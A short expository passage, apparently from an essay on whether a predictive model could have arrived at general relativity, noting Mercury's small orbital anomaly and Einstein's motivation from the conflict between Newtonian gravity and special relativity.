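General relativity would be harder to reach by prediction alone, because Newton's theory already predicted the planets' motions very well. The unexplained part of Mercury's motion was about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein was looking for a new theory mainly because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. To reach the theory as he did, a model would have to treat a conflict between two successful theories as a problem worth solving, even though solving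 it would hardly improve its predictions.
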